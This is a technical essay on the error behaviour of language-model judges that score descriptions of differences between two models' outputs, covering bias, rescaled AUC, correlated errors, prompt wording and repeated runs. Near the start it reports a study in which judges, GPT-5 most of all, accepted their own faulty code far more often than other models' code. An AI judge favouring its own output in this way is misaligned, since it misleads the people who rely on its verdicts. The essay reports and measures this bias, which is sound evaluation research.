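*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges are more lenient towards their own answers. Twelve models answered the same prompts, then judged all the answers, giving a yes or no for one criterion at a time. On two of the benchmarks, a program could determine the true label. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has coding problems with tests that a solution must pass. For each judge, Pombal and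 colleagues divided the false-positive rate on its own answers by its average false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models.

On IFEval, this ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but usually only slightly, and the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. One of these, Qwen 3 235B, had a ratio of 1.30. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios ranged from 0.83 to 20. GPT-5 had the highest ratio and was also the most accurate judge on that benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

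A ratio of error rates doesn't show how far the explained share would move, because the formula depends on the difference between the rates. A twentyfold ratio could mean 0.2% against 4%, or 2% against 40%. In the running example, where the false-positive rate on B is 10%, a ratio of 1.30 would mean 13% on A. A description that holds for 20% of both sources would then get a share of about 5%. The false share of 24% in the table requires a ratio of 2.5.

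GPT-5 might accept its own faulty code because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and it was zero in the easiest. The cause matters for studying self-preference but not for estimating the explained share. If A's failures are harder to spot than B's, the judge's specificity is lower on A, which distorts the gap between A and B as much as an equal drop caused by self-preference would.

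Judges' recognition of their own answers seems to play some part. The researchers asked nine of the judges to guess which answers were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Using several judges reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A majority vote of five models from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers on LiveCodeBench from 20 to about 4.

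Results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of error. HealthBench has no program to supply true labels, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Compared with its average treatment of all models, the small judge Qwen 3 4B scored GPT-5 about 7 points too low and Llama 4 Maverick about 7 points too high. A judge that errs equally on every model could produce this pattern without any bias against GPT-5, because equal errors pull high and low scores together, and GPT-5 had the highest reference score and Maverick one of the lowest. Equal errors don't explain GPT-5's verdicts as a judge, which raised its own top score by almost 5 points.

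### Guessing the source instead of checking the description

Some systems encourage the judge to look for signs of the source. Pope and colleagues give their judge a description of how two models differ, one prompt and one response. They ask it to score how much more the response resembles one model's writing than the other's, rather than to decide whether the description is true of the response. The AUC then measures how well the judge can tell the models apart with the description's help.

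A judge can tell two sources apart well even when the description is false. Suppose the description is "Model A is better organised and more honest", but 20% of the texts from each source are dishonest, so the honesty claim is false. The judge detects honesty poorly but can detect lists, and it assigns every text with a numbered list to A. It therefore picks A for 75% of A's texts and 25% of B's. The gap is 0.50, the AUC is 0.75 and the explained share is 100%.

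If we treat those answers as verdicts on honesty, they carry no information about it in either source. The judge answers yes 75% of the time on A's texts and 25% of the time on B's, whether or not the text is honest, so J is 0 for both. Both terms with J in the general formula vanish, and the whole gap of 0.50 is the difference in specificity, 0.75 − 0.25.

Pope and colleagues say that a validated description has helped a judge infer which model wrote a text, but that some of its clauses may not accurately explain why the models differ. They also note that the procedure favours descriptions that bundle several correlated differences. One such description says that a base model digresses, contradicts itself and "occasionally endorses problematic statements", while a version trained on reasoning examples works step by step and stresses ethical limits. A judge could identify the second model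 from its step-by-step style alone. The high score therefore doesn't show that the base model endorses problematic statements more often, which is the difference a safety researcher would care about.

Their experiment with known differences suggests how much a description can miss and still score well. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. For each of 36 personas, the system generated descriptions from prompts on 35 other topics. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the statistical test, with a mean AUC of 0.94. Another language model then checked which descriptions named the persona. It agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

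In every run, at least one description named the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced a description that did. Those descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.96, while the ones that didn't name the persona still reached 0.90, or 0.80 when rescaled. Many of the descriptions that didn't name it may be true, since Pope and colleagues found that they usually captured related but less specific traits. But a researcher who saw only the AUC of 0.90 would have little reason to suspect that the description had missed what was changed.

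The estimate also depends on the judge. For a model with ten edited facts, replacing the usual judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowered the mean AUC from 0.63 to 0.57 and roughly halved the rescaled value, from 0.25 to 0.13. The drop could mean that Gemini was a noisier judge of the same property or that Qwen was better at picking up other signs of the source, and the AUC doesn't show which.

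Pope and colleagues also tested a model with very few differences to find, a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. About 10 of 50 passed on a set of sentences to complete, with a mean AUC of 0.59. They conclude that the system doesn't report differences where there are none.

That is reassuring about chance findings, but it provides little evidence about false descriptions of models that really do differ. When two models' responses are almost indistinguishable, a judge has no lists or other signs to use, so even a very suggestible judge will score near 0.50. A harder test would use two models that are easy to tell apart and descriptions already known to be false, which is the idea behind placebo descriptions.

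### Why the share stops at 100%

Total variation distance limits how far these errors can inflate the share, because the judged gap can't exceed it, however biased the judge is. Whether the judge answers yes to a text is itself a yes-or-no property of that text. The judged gap is the difference in that property's rate between the sources, and total variation distance is the largest such difference over all yes-or-no properties. If the judge sometimes changes its answer to the same text, the judged gap is an average over several such properties, so it still can't exceed the maximum.

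This holds when the share is computed over the whole population of texts, the denominator is the true total, and the judge sees only the sample. If a reported share is above 100%, one of these conditions was not met.

The error is most likely in the total. In the case with a judged gap of 0.23, a classifier that is right only 60% of the time, when 75% is possible, gives a total of 0.20 and a share of 115%.

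Sampling noise can also push the share above 100% when it is already high. The judge that follows numbered lists has a gap of exactly 0.50 in the population. With 100 texts from each source, about half the repetitions would give a share above 100%, and about one in six would give a share above 112%, even if the total were known exactly.

The judge may also have information the classifier lacked. If the question or a file name reveals the source, the judge could answer yes for all of A's texts and no for all of B's. The gap would then be 1.00 and the share 200%.

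Showing the judge the prompt as well as the response can cause a subtler mismatch. Suppose A answers "yes" to every question about history and "no" to every question about science, B does the reverse, and half the questions are about each subject. A and B then give the same distribution of responses, so a classifier that sees only the responses gives a total of zero, while a judge that also sees the questions can identify the source every time. Pope and colleagues show their judge both the prompt and the response, so any total used with their scores would have to come from a classifier that sees both.

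A share below 100% is not evidence that the judge is sound. The list-following judge reached 100% with verdicts that carried no information about honesty. A small difference between the models limits the gap, but the share can still be wrong. If the total discrepancy is only 0.05, a false gap of 0.05 makes a description that explains nothing appear to explain everything.

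## How errors combine when several descriptions are scored together

Most systems return a list of ten or twenty descriptions, and researchers want to know how much of the difference the whole list explains. The judge's errors on one description can offset its errors on another, or the errors can all bias the estimate in the same direction.

### Counting patterns instead of adding gaps

Suppose "mentions a parent" is true of 30% of A's texts and 15% of B's, and every text that mentions a parent also mentions family. The true rate gaps are 0.15 for parents and 0.20 for family. Adding them gives 0.35, a share of 70%, but this double-counts the texts that mention a parent.

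The remedy is to compare how often each pattern of answers occurs in A and B. Both descriptions hold for 30% of A's texts and 15% of B's, only "mentions family" holds for 10% and 5%, and neither holds for 60% and 80%. A's share is 15 and 5 points higher than B's for the first two patterns and 20 points lower for the third. The total variation distance is the sum of the differences where A's share is higher, which is 0.20. Together, the two descriptions explain 40%, the same as "mentions family" alone.

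A set of descriptions can also explain more than the sum of its members. Suppose A writes equal numbers of cheerful poems and gloomy letters, and B writes equal numbers of gloomy poems and cheerful letters. Then "is a poem" and "is cheerful" each have a rate gap of zero, but together they always identify the source.

Twenty descriptions with yes-or-no verdicts have over a million possible patterns, far more than the number of texts in most studies. When few texts share each pattern, estimating from the counts biases the result upwards. Researchers therefore usually train a classifier on the verdicts and score its predictions on new texts. A logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each description, so it would miss the cheerful poems unless the analyst included a term for the combination.

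### A paraphrase that seems to add something

Suppose the list contains "mentions family" and "refers to relatives", which have the same true label for every text. The judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 on both. Its errors on the two are independent, so missing one description in a text that mentions family doesn't change its chance of missing the other.

| Verdicts | Family texts | Other texts | All of A | All of B | A minus B |
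|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two yeses | 64% | 1% | 26.2% | 13.6% | +12.6 points |
| One yes | 32% | 18% | 23.6% | 20.8% | +2.8 points |
| No yes | 4% | 81% | 50.2% | 65.6% | −15.4 points |

The judged discrepancy is 0.126 + 0.028 = 0.154, compared with 0.14 for one description, and the share rises from 28% to 30.8%, even though the second description captures no additional real difference. The extra 0.014 comes from texts that got a no on the first description and a yes on the second, which make up 11.8% of A's texts and 10.4% of B's. The second verdict gives the judge another chance to detect family in texts where the first verdict missed it.

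In effect, the two questions act as one better judge. A rule that answers yes if either verdict is yes has sensitivity 0.96 and specificity 0.81, so J is 0.77, and 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154. Three paraphrases would give a share of 34.7%, and five would give 37.3%. The share would not exceed 40% with any number of paraphrases, because the data-processing inequality applies to whole patterns of verdicts as long as the errors don't depend on the source.

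The paraphrase brings the set's share closer to the truth, but it is misleading about what each description contributes. A researcher who sees the share rise by 2.8 points may conclude that "refers to relatives" captures something that "mentions family" misses. A significance test would support that conclusion, because among texts with a no on the first description, the second gets a yes for 19% of A's and 14% of B's. With 5,000 texts from each source, that difference is about six standard errors.

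Removing descriptions one at a time errs in the other direction, by underestimating how much overlapping descriptions explain. Removing either paraphrase lowers the score by only 2.8 points, so each seems to explain almost nothing, although removing both would lose the whole 30.8%.

### When the errors are shared

Independent errors are the best case for averaging out noise. If the judge's errors on the two paraphrases have a correlation of c, both among family texts and among the others, then

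judged discrepancy = 0.154 − 0.014 × c

When c is 1, the second verdict copies the first, so the share is back at 28%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At a correlation of 0.39, the second paraphrase would raise the share to 29.7%. The correlation could easily be higher when one model gives both verdicts.

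Shared errors do more harm when they depend on the source. For example, the earlier judge has a false positive rate of 32.5% on texts with a numbered list and 2.5% on texts without one, and lists are three times as common in A. If no text in either source weighs alternatives or warns of risks, each of these two descriptions still has a false gap of 0.15 and a share of 30%.

Together, the two false descriptions explain 49.5% of the total discrepancy. Three such descriptions would explain 62%, and ten would explain 86%. Averaging still makes the measurement more precise, but the measurement is of lists, which account for the whole difference between A and B.

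Each false description also looks like a separate finding. Among texts where the judge answers no to the first description, it answers yes to the second for 23% of A's texts and 8% of B's, so the second description stays significant in a joint regression. The researcher ends up with ten behaviours that seem distinct but all reflect the same formatting habit.

### One description per call, or many

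Asking about every description in one call can also make the judge repeat the same mistake. A good general impression of a text can bias all the verdicts on it, which psychologists call a halo effect. The judge's earlier verdicts also stay in its context and can influence later ones. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models grade 25 texts per prompt. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Those prompts asked one question about many texts, but a model answering many questions about one text also has its earlier answers in context.

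*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested how judging several criteria in one call affects judges that choose the better of two responses to a question about an image. People had chosen the better response on each criterion separately, and their choice often depended on the criterion. For example, one response was more complete and the other more accurate. The judges saw either one criterion per call or all of them together, with an instruction to treat each independently.

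On open-ended questions with such a conflict, GPT-4o reflected at least one conflict in its choices 66% of the time with separate calls, but 39% with a joint call. Its accuracy on individual criteria fell much less, from 70% to 65%. Across four judges and two kinds of task, the judges reflected conflicts less often with a joint call in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was one of GPT-5's two comparisons, and its accuracy rose by about 2 points in both.

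With newer judges, joint scoring has a small effect on accuracy and a larger one on individual verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models make about 5,000 decisions both jointly and separately. Accuracy clearly differed in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and the joint call was more accurate in two of those. Switching between the two methods changed 12% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge, compared with 7% to 14% when identical joint calls were repeated.

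Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, asked eight models to code tweets on up to 25 variables at once. With ten variables, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of the single-variable result for all but one model. With 25, seven of the eight lost 1.6 to 6.1 points. A prompt of the same length with only four variables did as well as a short prompt, so the loss came from the number of questions, not the length of the prompt.

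Pipal and colleagues conclude that up to ten variables per prompt is viable. That is reasonable for a study that needs accurate labels, but less reassuring for scoring a set of descriptions, because accuracy does not show how errors are distributed across texts. A judge that gets 10% of its verdicts wrong can scatter the errors over many texts or concentrate them in a few where it gets nearly everything wrong. The *Multi-Crit* results come closest to measuring this distribution, but they concern choices between two responses, not yes-or-no verdicts on one text.

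Separate calls cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, although they required 4.9 times as many requests. They prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but they don't correct errors caused by the text itself. For example, a judge that responds to numbered lists will respond to them in every call.

Human labels can have the same fault. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in the scores that twelve language models gave to different traits of the same essays. On the two sets of essays where the comparison was most direct, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater. People who label a text for ten descriptions in one sitting may therefore make correlated errors across descriptions, so collecting labels one description at a time, as Xiong and colleagues did, is safer.

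### How published systems score sets

*Explaining Datasets in Words*, the 2024 system by Zhong and colleagues, chooses its descriptions as a set from the start. It scores the set by how well a model that uses all the verdicts together predicts the data. A description's usefulness is how much the score drops when the system removes it. The system repeatedly tries to replace the least useful description with a better one.

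This discourages repetition, since a perfect paraphrase adds nothing if the verdicts are correct. When the verdicts are noisy, a paraphrase appears somewhat useful, as in the family example. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are sometimes redundant.

The test used data with known reference descriptions and compared the verdicts on each learned description with the reference labels. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if most yes verdicts are right and most true cases get a yes. The average was 0.64 for grouping texts by topic and 0.73 for telling classes of news articles apart. A low F1 can come from a wrong description or from wrong verdicts. In one dataset, the system learned "a specific species of plant or animal" where the references had "plant" and "animal" separately. It scored 0.68 and 0.65 against them, but even a perfect judge would have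 scored well below 1 with that description.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs. This method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features of texts, selects the features that predict an outcome, and has GPT-4o describe them. The outcome can be the text's source, such as the party of a speaker in the US Congress. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges whether each description fits each new text, and a single regression on all the verdicts gives a score for the whole set of descriptions.

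With 20 descriptions per dataset, the AUC was 0.70 for predicting a speaker's party and 0.69 for predicting which of two headlines got more clicks. For restaurant reviews, the descriptions explained 76% of the variance in star ratings. An AUC of 0.70 becomes 0.40 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 1, but the 0.40 can't be read as a share explained without an estimate of the total that could be explained.

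The restaurant results show why the variance explained by each description alone can't be added to get a total. Fifteen descriptions were significant in the joint regression, and their individual figures add up to 469%, because many describe the same complaint. For example, three of the fifteen are "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff", "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management".

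Movva and colleagues also use the number of significant descriptions to measure breadth, reasoning that a joint regression penalises redundancy. HypotheSAEs had 45 significant descriptions out of 60 across the three datasets, and the best of three earlier methods had 24. The advantage is large, but the count is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. The three complaints about staff may capture real differences in meaning or may be three noisy measurements of one thing, and the regression cannot distinguish these cases.

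The comparison with human labels used Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had already sorted by topic. The average F1 between GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and the matching human topic ranged from 0.47 to 0.67. This score also mixes errors in the description with errors in the verdict. The description "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" scored only 0.52, but the human category was Atlantic storms, so a correct yes on a Pacific typhoon would count as a mistake. Separating the two kinds of error would require people to judge the same description on the same texts.

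### What a description adds beyond known factors

An analyst can put known factors into the regression first, then measure how much the descriptions improve it. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues started with 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. Counts of these phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 descriptions raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 were still significant. For the headlines, they started with five descriptions from earlier research, which gave an AUC of 0.59. Adding their own 15 descriptions raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

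The result for the speeches is more convincing than the result for the headlines. A program counts phrases without error, so the descriptions can't gain credit from phrases it missed. For the headlines, GPT-4o-mini also judged the five earlier descriptions, so a new description could gain credit from the model's mistakes on them, as "mentions a birthday" did in the reweighting example.

Known factors can also explain why a description differs between sources. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks. Mentions of parks help predict a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks are not a partisan issue. The paper's system lets the researcher name such factors and looks for differences within groups that share them. One version subtracts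 each group's average from its texts, leaving only differences within the group, and gives small groups more weight. In a test where the relevant topics were rare in one source, this version's descriptions reached an F1 of 0.53 against the known answers, compared with 0.23 for the same method without the grouping.

The same idea removes the false findings caused by numbered lists. The judge treats both sources alike among texts with a list and among texts without one, so the gap disappears within each group, however many false descriptions there are. This works because a program can detect lists reliably and the analyst thought to check for them. But if A gives more safety warnings because it adds one to every list, comparing texts with lists only to each other hides part of that real difference.

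Averaging over groups can also fail when a description is more common in A in one group and more common in B in another. Xu and colleagues built such a case from congressional bills by swapping the sources' topics between the periods before and after 2011. Only the version of their system that estimated a separate effect for each period recovered the differences.

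## How the wording and format of the judge's question change the result

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the question as well as on the model. A model asked whether a text "clearly" mentions family will miss more texts that do, and wrongly flag fewer that don't, than if it were asked whether the text mentions family "in any way". Published systems also differ in what they show the judge and in how they tell it to handle unclear cases.

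### One text or two

Jiang and colleagues show their judge one response and one description, and ask for a yes or no. Their instruction to count implicit signs of a property raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, while "If you are unsure, answer 'NO'" does the opposite. The judge must write a few sentences of reasoning before it answers. For a near miss, it must also write a version of the text that would have qualified, which should improve specificity by making the judge spell out what is missing.

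A judge that sees only one text at a time can't favour whichever text comes first. But it has nothing to compare the text with, so it has to apply its own cut-off for a description such as "gives detailed explanations". Jiang and colleagues count a difference as valid if the judged rates are more than 1 percentage point apart. Judge errors alone can exceed this threshold. When neither model shows a behaviour, the judged gap is the difference between the two false-positive rates, so a specificity of 0.90 on one model and 0.88 on the other would produce a gap of 2 percentage points.

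The judge of Kempf and colleagues compares both models' responses on up to ten descriptions per call, which can link its errors, as described above. It answers "N/A" if neither response fits a description better, but only after working through four tie-breakers. The first tells it to prefer a response that doesn't violate the description over one that does. A response with no safety warning could therefore get credit for "gives safety warnings" because the other response mocks such warnings. Kempf and colleagues thus push their judge to choose a response in doubtful cases, where Jiang and colleagues have theirs answer no. This should help the judge pick up fainter differences, but it should also produce more verdicts on pairs where neither response really shows the behaviour.

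A perfect judge would give the same answer in either format if it chose a text only when that text alone fitted the description. If we pair A's and B's texts at random, A's text alone mentions family in 32% of pairs and B's alone in 12%. The difference is 0.20, which is the true rate gap. In another 8% of pairs both texts mention family, and Kempf and colleagues' judge picks the one that mentions it more strongly. If that were always A's text, the judge would make no errors, but the difference would be 0.28 and the explained share would be 56% instead of 40%.

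A pairwise difference therefore behaves like the rescaled AUC, which can reach 0.75 when the total variation distance is 0.50. Dividing the difference by that distance could give a share of up to 150%, because each judgment uses more than one sample.

Judging responses in pairs also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose neither model ever shows a behaviour, but the judge picks the first response as showing it in 20% of pairs. If A's response always came first, the judged difference would be 0.20, a share of 40%. Kempf and colleagues swap the order at random in half of the pairs, so the false picks divide evenly between the models and the difference averages zero.

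The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues asks about every pair twice. The question is whether one text is, for example, "more positive" than the other, and the second time the texts change places:

score = ½ × [V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1]

V(x₁, x₀) is 1 if the judge agrees that x₁ is more positive than x₀, and 0 if it doesn't. Asking about each pair in both orders gives a score of 1 if the judge favours x₁ both times, 0 if it favours x₀ both times, and ½ if it gives the same answer to both questions. A bias towards the first text, or towards answering yes, then cancels within each pair instead of only on average. This takes twice as many calls and loses some sensitivity, because a real but slight difference scores ½ whenever the bias outweighs it.

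Neither kind of swapping helps with a judge that favours numbered lists, because the list moves with the text.

### Frequency, accuracy and a check by program

Kempf and colleagues object that judged differences mix how often a behaviour occurs with how reliably it identifies the model. The same objection applies to the judge's noise. Their description about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. If a noisier judge also picked a response at random in 5% of the remaining pairs, the frequency would rise to 8.2% and the accuracy would fall to 71%, because most of the judge's picks would be guesses. The net difference would still be 0.034, so a researcher who saw only that figure would not notice the guessing.

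For a few descriptions, a program can check the judge. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A search for table formatting found tables in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's. The judge reported a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs, which Kempf and colleagues take as a sign that judged frequencies reflect real ones. The program's counts imply that exactly one response contains a table in 13% to 15% of pairs, so the judge may have missed some, although part of the shortfall could be chance with 500 pairs.

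A second description was that a fine-tuned model's responses were "significantly shorter". They averaged 68 tokens (words or parts of words), against 496 for the original model. The judge reported a difference in 83% of pairs and named the right model in 94% of those. Tables and length are among the easiest properties of a text to judge, so these results are weak evidence of how well the judge would handle a description such as "is evasive about risks".

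### A strict prompt and a lenient one

Changing a prompt can change both judged rates a lot while barely changing the share. Suppose a strict prompt for "mentions family" has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.97, and a lenient one has 0.92 and 0.75. The true rates are still 40% and 20%, and the total is 0.50. The last column shows the reweighting credit in the earlier case where family accounts for the whole difference, so true labels would give 100%.

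| Prompt | J | Judged rates (A, B) | Judged gap | Explained share | Reweighting credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.62 | 27.8%, 15.4% | 0.124 | 25% | 47% |
| Usual | 0.70 | 38%, 24% | 0.14 | 28% | 43% |
| Lenient | 0.67 | 51.8%, 38.4% | 0.134 | 27% | 30% |

A's judged rate is nearly twice as high under the lenient prompt as under the strict one, so anyone reporting the rates themselves would draw very different conclusions from the two prompts. But the judged gap is J × true gap, and J is only 0.05 lower under the strict prompt, because its specificity is 0.22 higher and its sensitivity 0.27 lower. As long as the errors are the same for both sources, a prompt changes the share only by changing J.

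False alarms lower the credit more under reweighting. The lenient prompt has a higher J than the strict prompt, but its many false alarms cut its credit to 30%, compared with 47% for the strict prompt.

When the behaviour is rare, the researcher also needs fewer texts with a strict prompt than with a lenient one. Suppose the true rates are 4% and 2%. The judged rates are 5.5% and 4.2% with the strict prompt, and 27.7% and 26.3% with the lenient one. The two gaps are almost equal, but nearly nine in ten of the yes verdicts under the lenient prompt are false alarms. For rare behaviours, it therefore helps to tell the judge "if unsure, answer NO", because the researcher in this example would need more than three and a half times as many texts with the lenient prompt to measure the gap with the same relative precision.

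The strict prompt also limits how much the estimate shifts when the judge treats the sources differently. Suppose false positives are 1.4 times as common on A's texts as on B's, perhaps because A is wordier. With the strict prompt, the false-positive rates become 4.2% and 3%, and the estimated share rises from 25% to 26%. With the lenient prompt, the rates become 35% and 25%, and the estimated share rises from 27% to 39%, which happens to be close to the true share. But if only 20% of each source's texts mentioned family, the true share would be zero, and the estimate would be 2% with the strict prompt and 16% with the lenient one.

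### How much wording matters in practice

Rewording the question can change a judge's answers substantially when the two options are close. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a language model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Restructuring the sentence without changing its meaning shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

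The answer format mattered too. GPT-4o mini almost always answered no when asked whether plan A was better, but it leaned towards yes on a five-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100. All these tests used the same pair of plans, so wording might change a rate measured over thousands of texts by more or less than it changed this one verdict.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) covered more texts and newer models. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and gave the same instructions to three doctoral students and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. When the researchers varied the prompts, most models changed their verdicts mainly on texts the students had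 also disagreed on.

Clear rules for what counted helped more than techniques such as giving the model a role. For one task, more detailed rules raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

If wording mainly affects borderline texts, its effect on the explained share depends on how common those texts are in each source. Suppose a more lenient wording turns every borderline no into a yes. If 10% of each source's texts are borderline, both judged rates rise by 10 points and the gap stays the same. If 15% of A's texts and 5% of B's are borderline, the gap grows by 0.10 and the share by 20 points. The second case could easily occur when two models differ in how often they hint at something instead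 of saying it.

Some descriptions are also more sensitive to the prompt than others. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) tested six prompts on GPT-5 and found that the prompt changed the reporting rate for nine of 21 possible readings of a citation but made little or no difference for several others. A researcher who finds one description stable across prompts therefore can't assume that the others are.

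### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how such choices affect conclusions, in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. This is the same comparison as a rate gap. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels differed from the human labels on whether the gap was significant or on its direction.

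For the best models, about 31% of conclusions were wrong, averaging over cases with and without a real difference. For the smallest models, about half were wrong. Missed differences were the most common error. GPT-4o missed 32% of the real differences and reversed the direction of 4%. It also found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none.

We would expect missed differences when J is below 1, but the false differences are harder to explain that way. Random labels, which carry no information and treat both groups alike, produced a false difference in only 8% of cases. GPT-4o's rate of 26% suggests that many of its errors depended on the group.

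GPT-4o was worse at estimating the size of the gap than at detecting whether it was significant, and the size matters more for an explained share. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a significant difference, its estimate of the gap was off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the gap in the human labels.

These figures may be too low because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the remaining ones were probably easier than usual. They may also be too high because a result that moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it counted as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near the threshold. The models are also old by now. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones label individual texts about as well as careful people do, but the study didn't test conclusions about differences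 between groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores can still disagree enough to change a study's findings.

A researcher could usually get the answer they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one 94% of the time. Some combination hid a real difference in 98% of cases and reversed one in 68%. With only the seven best models, some combination still produced a false difference 70% of the time, so requiring good models would prevent only some manipulation. Baumann and colleagues found that manipulation becomes harder if a result also has to hold across several models and prompts.

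In another part of the study, Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Features of the prompt accounted for only about 0.1% of the variance the regression explained, but it included just two such features: whether the prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief. It didn't include the exact wording. The whole regression also explained only 15% of the total variance, so wording could have substantial effects that it didn't capture.

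Even a complete regression could attribute none of the variance in errors to prompt choice, because it measures whether some prompts are worse on average. Suppose one prompt gives the wrong conclusion for half of all hypotheses and a second prompt does so for the other half. Both have a 50% error rate, so knowing which prompt a researcher used doesn't help predict an error, and prompt choice explains 0% of the variance. But a researcher who chooses between them separately for each hypothesis can be wrong every time.

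### What repeated runs remove

Asking the same question several times helps only with errors that vary between runs. Suppose that on each run, the judge has an 80% chance of answering yes for a text that mentions family and a 10% chance for any other text. Taking the majority answer from five runs raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.94 and specificity from 0.90 to 0.99, so the explained share rises from 28% to 37%.

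Now suppose the judge always recognises the same 80% of family texts and always misses the rest, perhaps because those use "Mum" and never "family". If its false alarms also recur on the same texts, five runs give the same verdicts as one, and the share stays at 28%. Voting can also make the judge miss more family texts. If a family text has a 40% chance of a yes on each run, the chance that most of five runs return a yes is 32%.

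Averaging the runs instead of taking a vote doesn't raise the share, even when the errors are random. Each of the five runs has expected rates of 38% and 24%, so their average does too. Averaging only makes the estimate less noisy.

Comparing two runs of the judge shows roughly how much a vote across runs could help. In the running example, if half the texts came from each source and all the judge's errors were random, two runs would disagree on about 22% of texts. If they disagree on only 5%, most of the errors repeat from run to run, and voting won't remove them.

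Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to 0 makes it pick its most probable answer each time, but that answer can still be wrong. Results can also vary between runs. When Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times at temperature 0, its probability of choosing one business plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

Repeating a prompt can also fail to reveal that a model's answers depend on the wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose 20 genes from the same data in response to two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time a prompt was repeated, but their lists for the two prompts had very few genes in common.

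For yes-or-no questions, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompts, 20 runs of each prompt, and two models. When comparing two sources, the extra prompts and models are probably more useful than the extra runs, because they can reveal errors that come from one wording or one model. Adding prompts or models can't reveal an error that every model makes, such as mistaking a tidy list for careful reasoning.

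### Fixing prompts in advance and reporting the range

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results for all of them. Registration works well when the data don't exist yet, but a language model is usually available from the start, so a researcher can try twenty prompts in private and then register the one that worked.

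Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose getting around this by registering the prompt now and running the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two questions where the true effect was zero: how many peer reviews were written by AI in 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days.

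Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, about 73% of the combinations that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. When Thomas and colleagues followed their own procedure with the newly released Grok 4.20, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one.

The threshold for counting a false effect was low. In the food task, 53 of 100 answers in the desired direction were enough, while a significance test would have required 59, so some of the effects that disappeared may have been small to begin with. About a quarter of the false effects did carry over, as we would expect if models share some of their errors.

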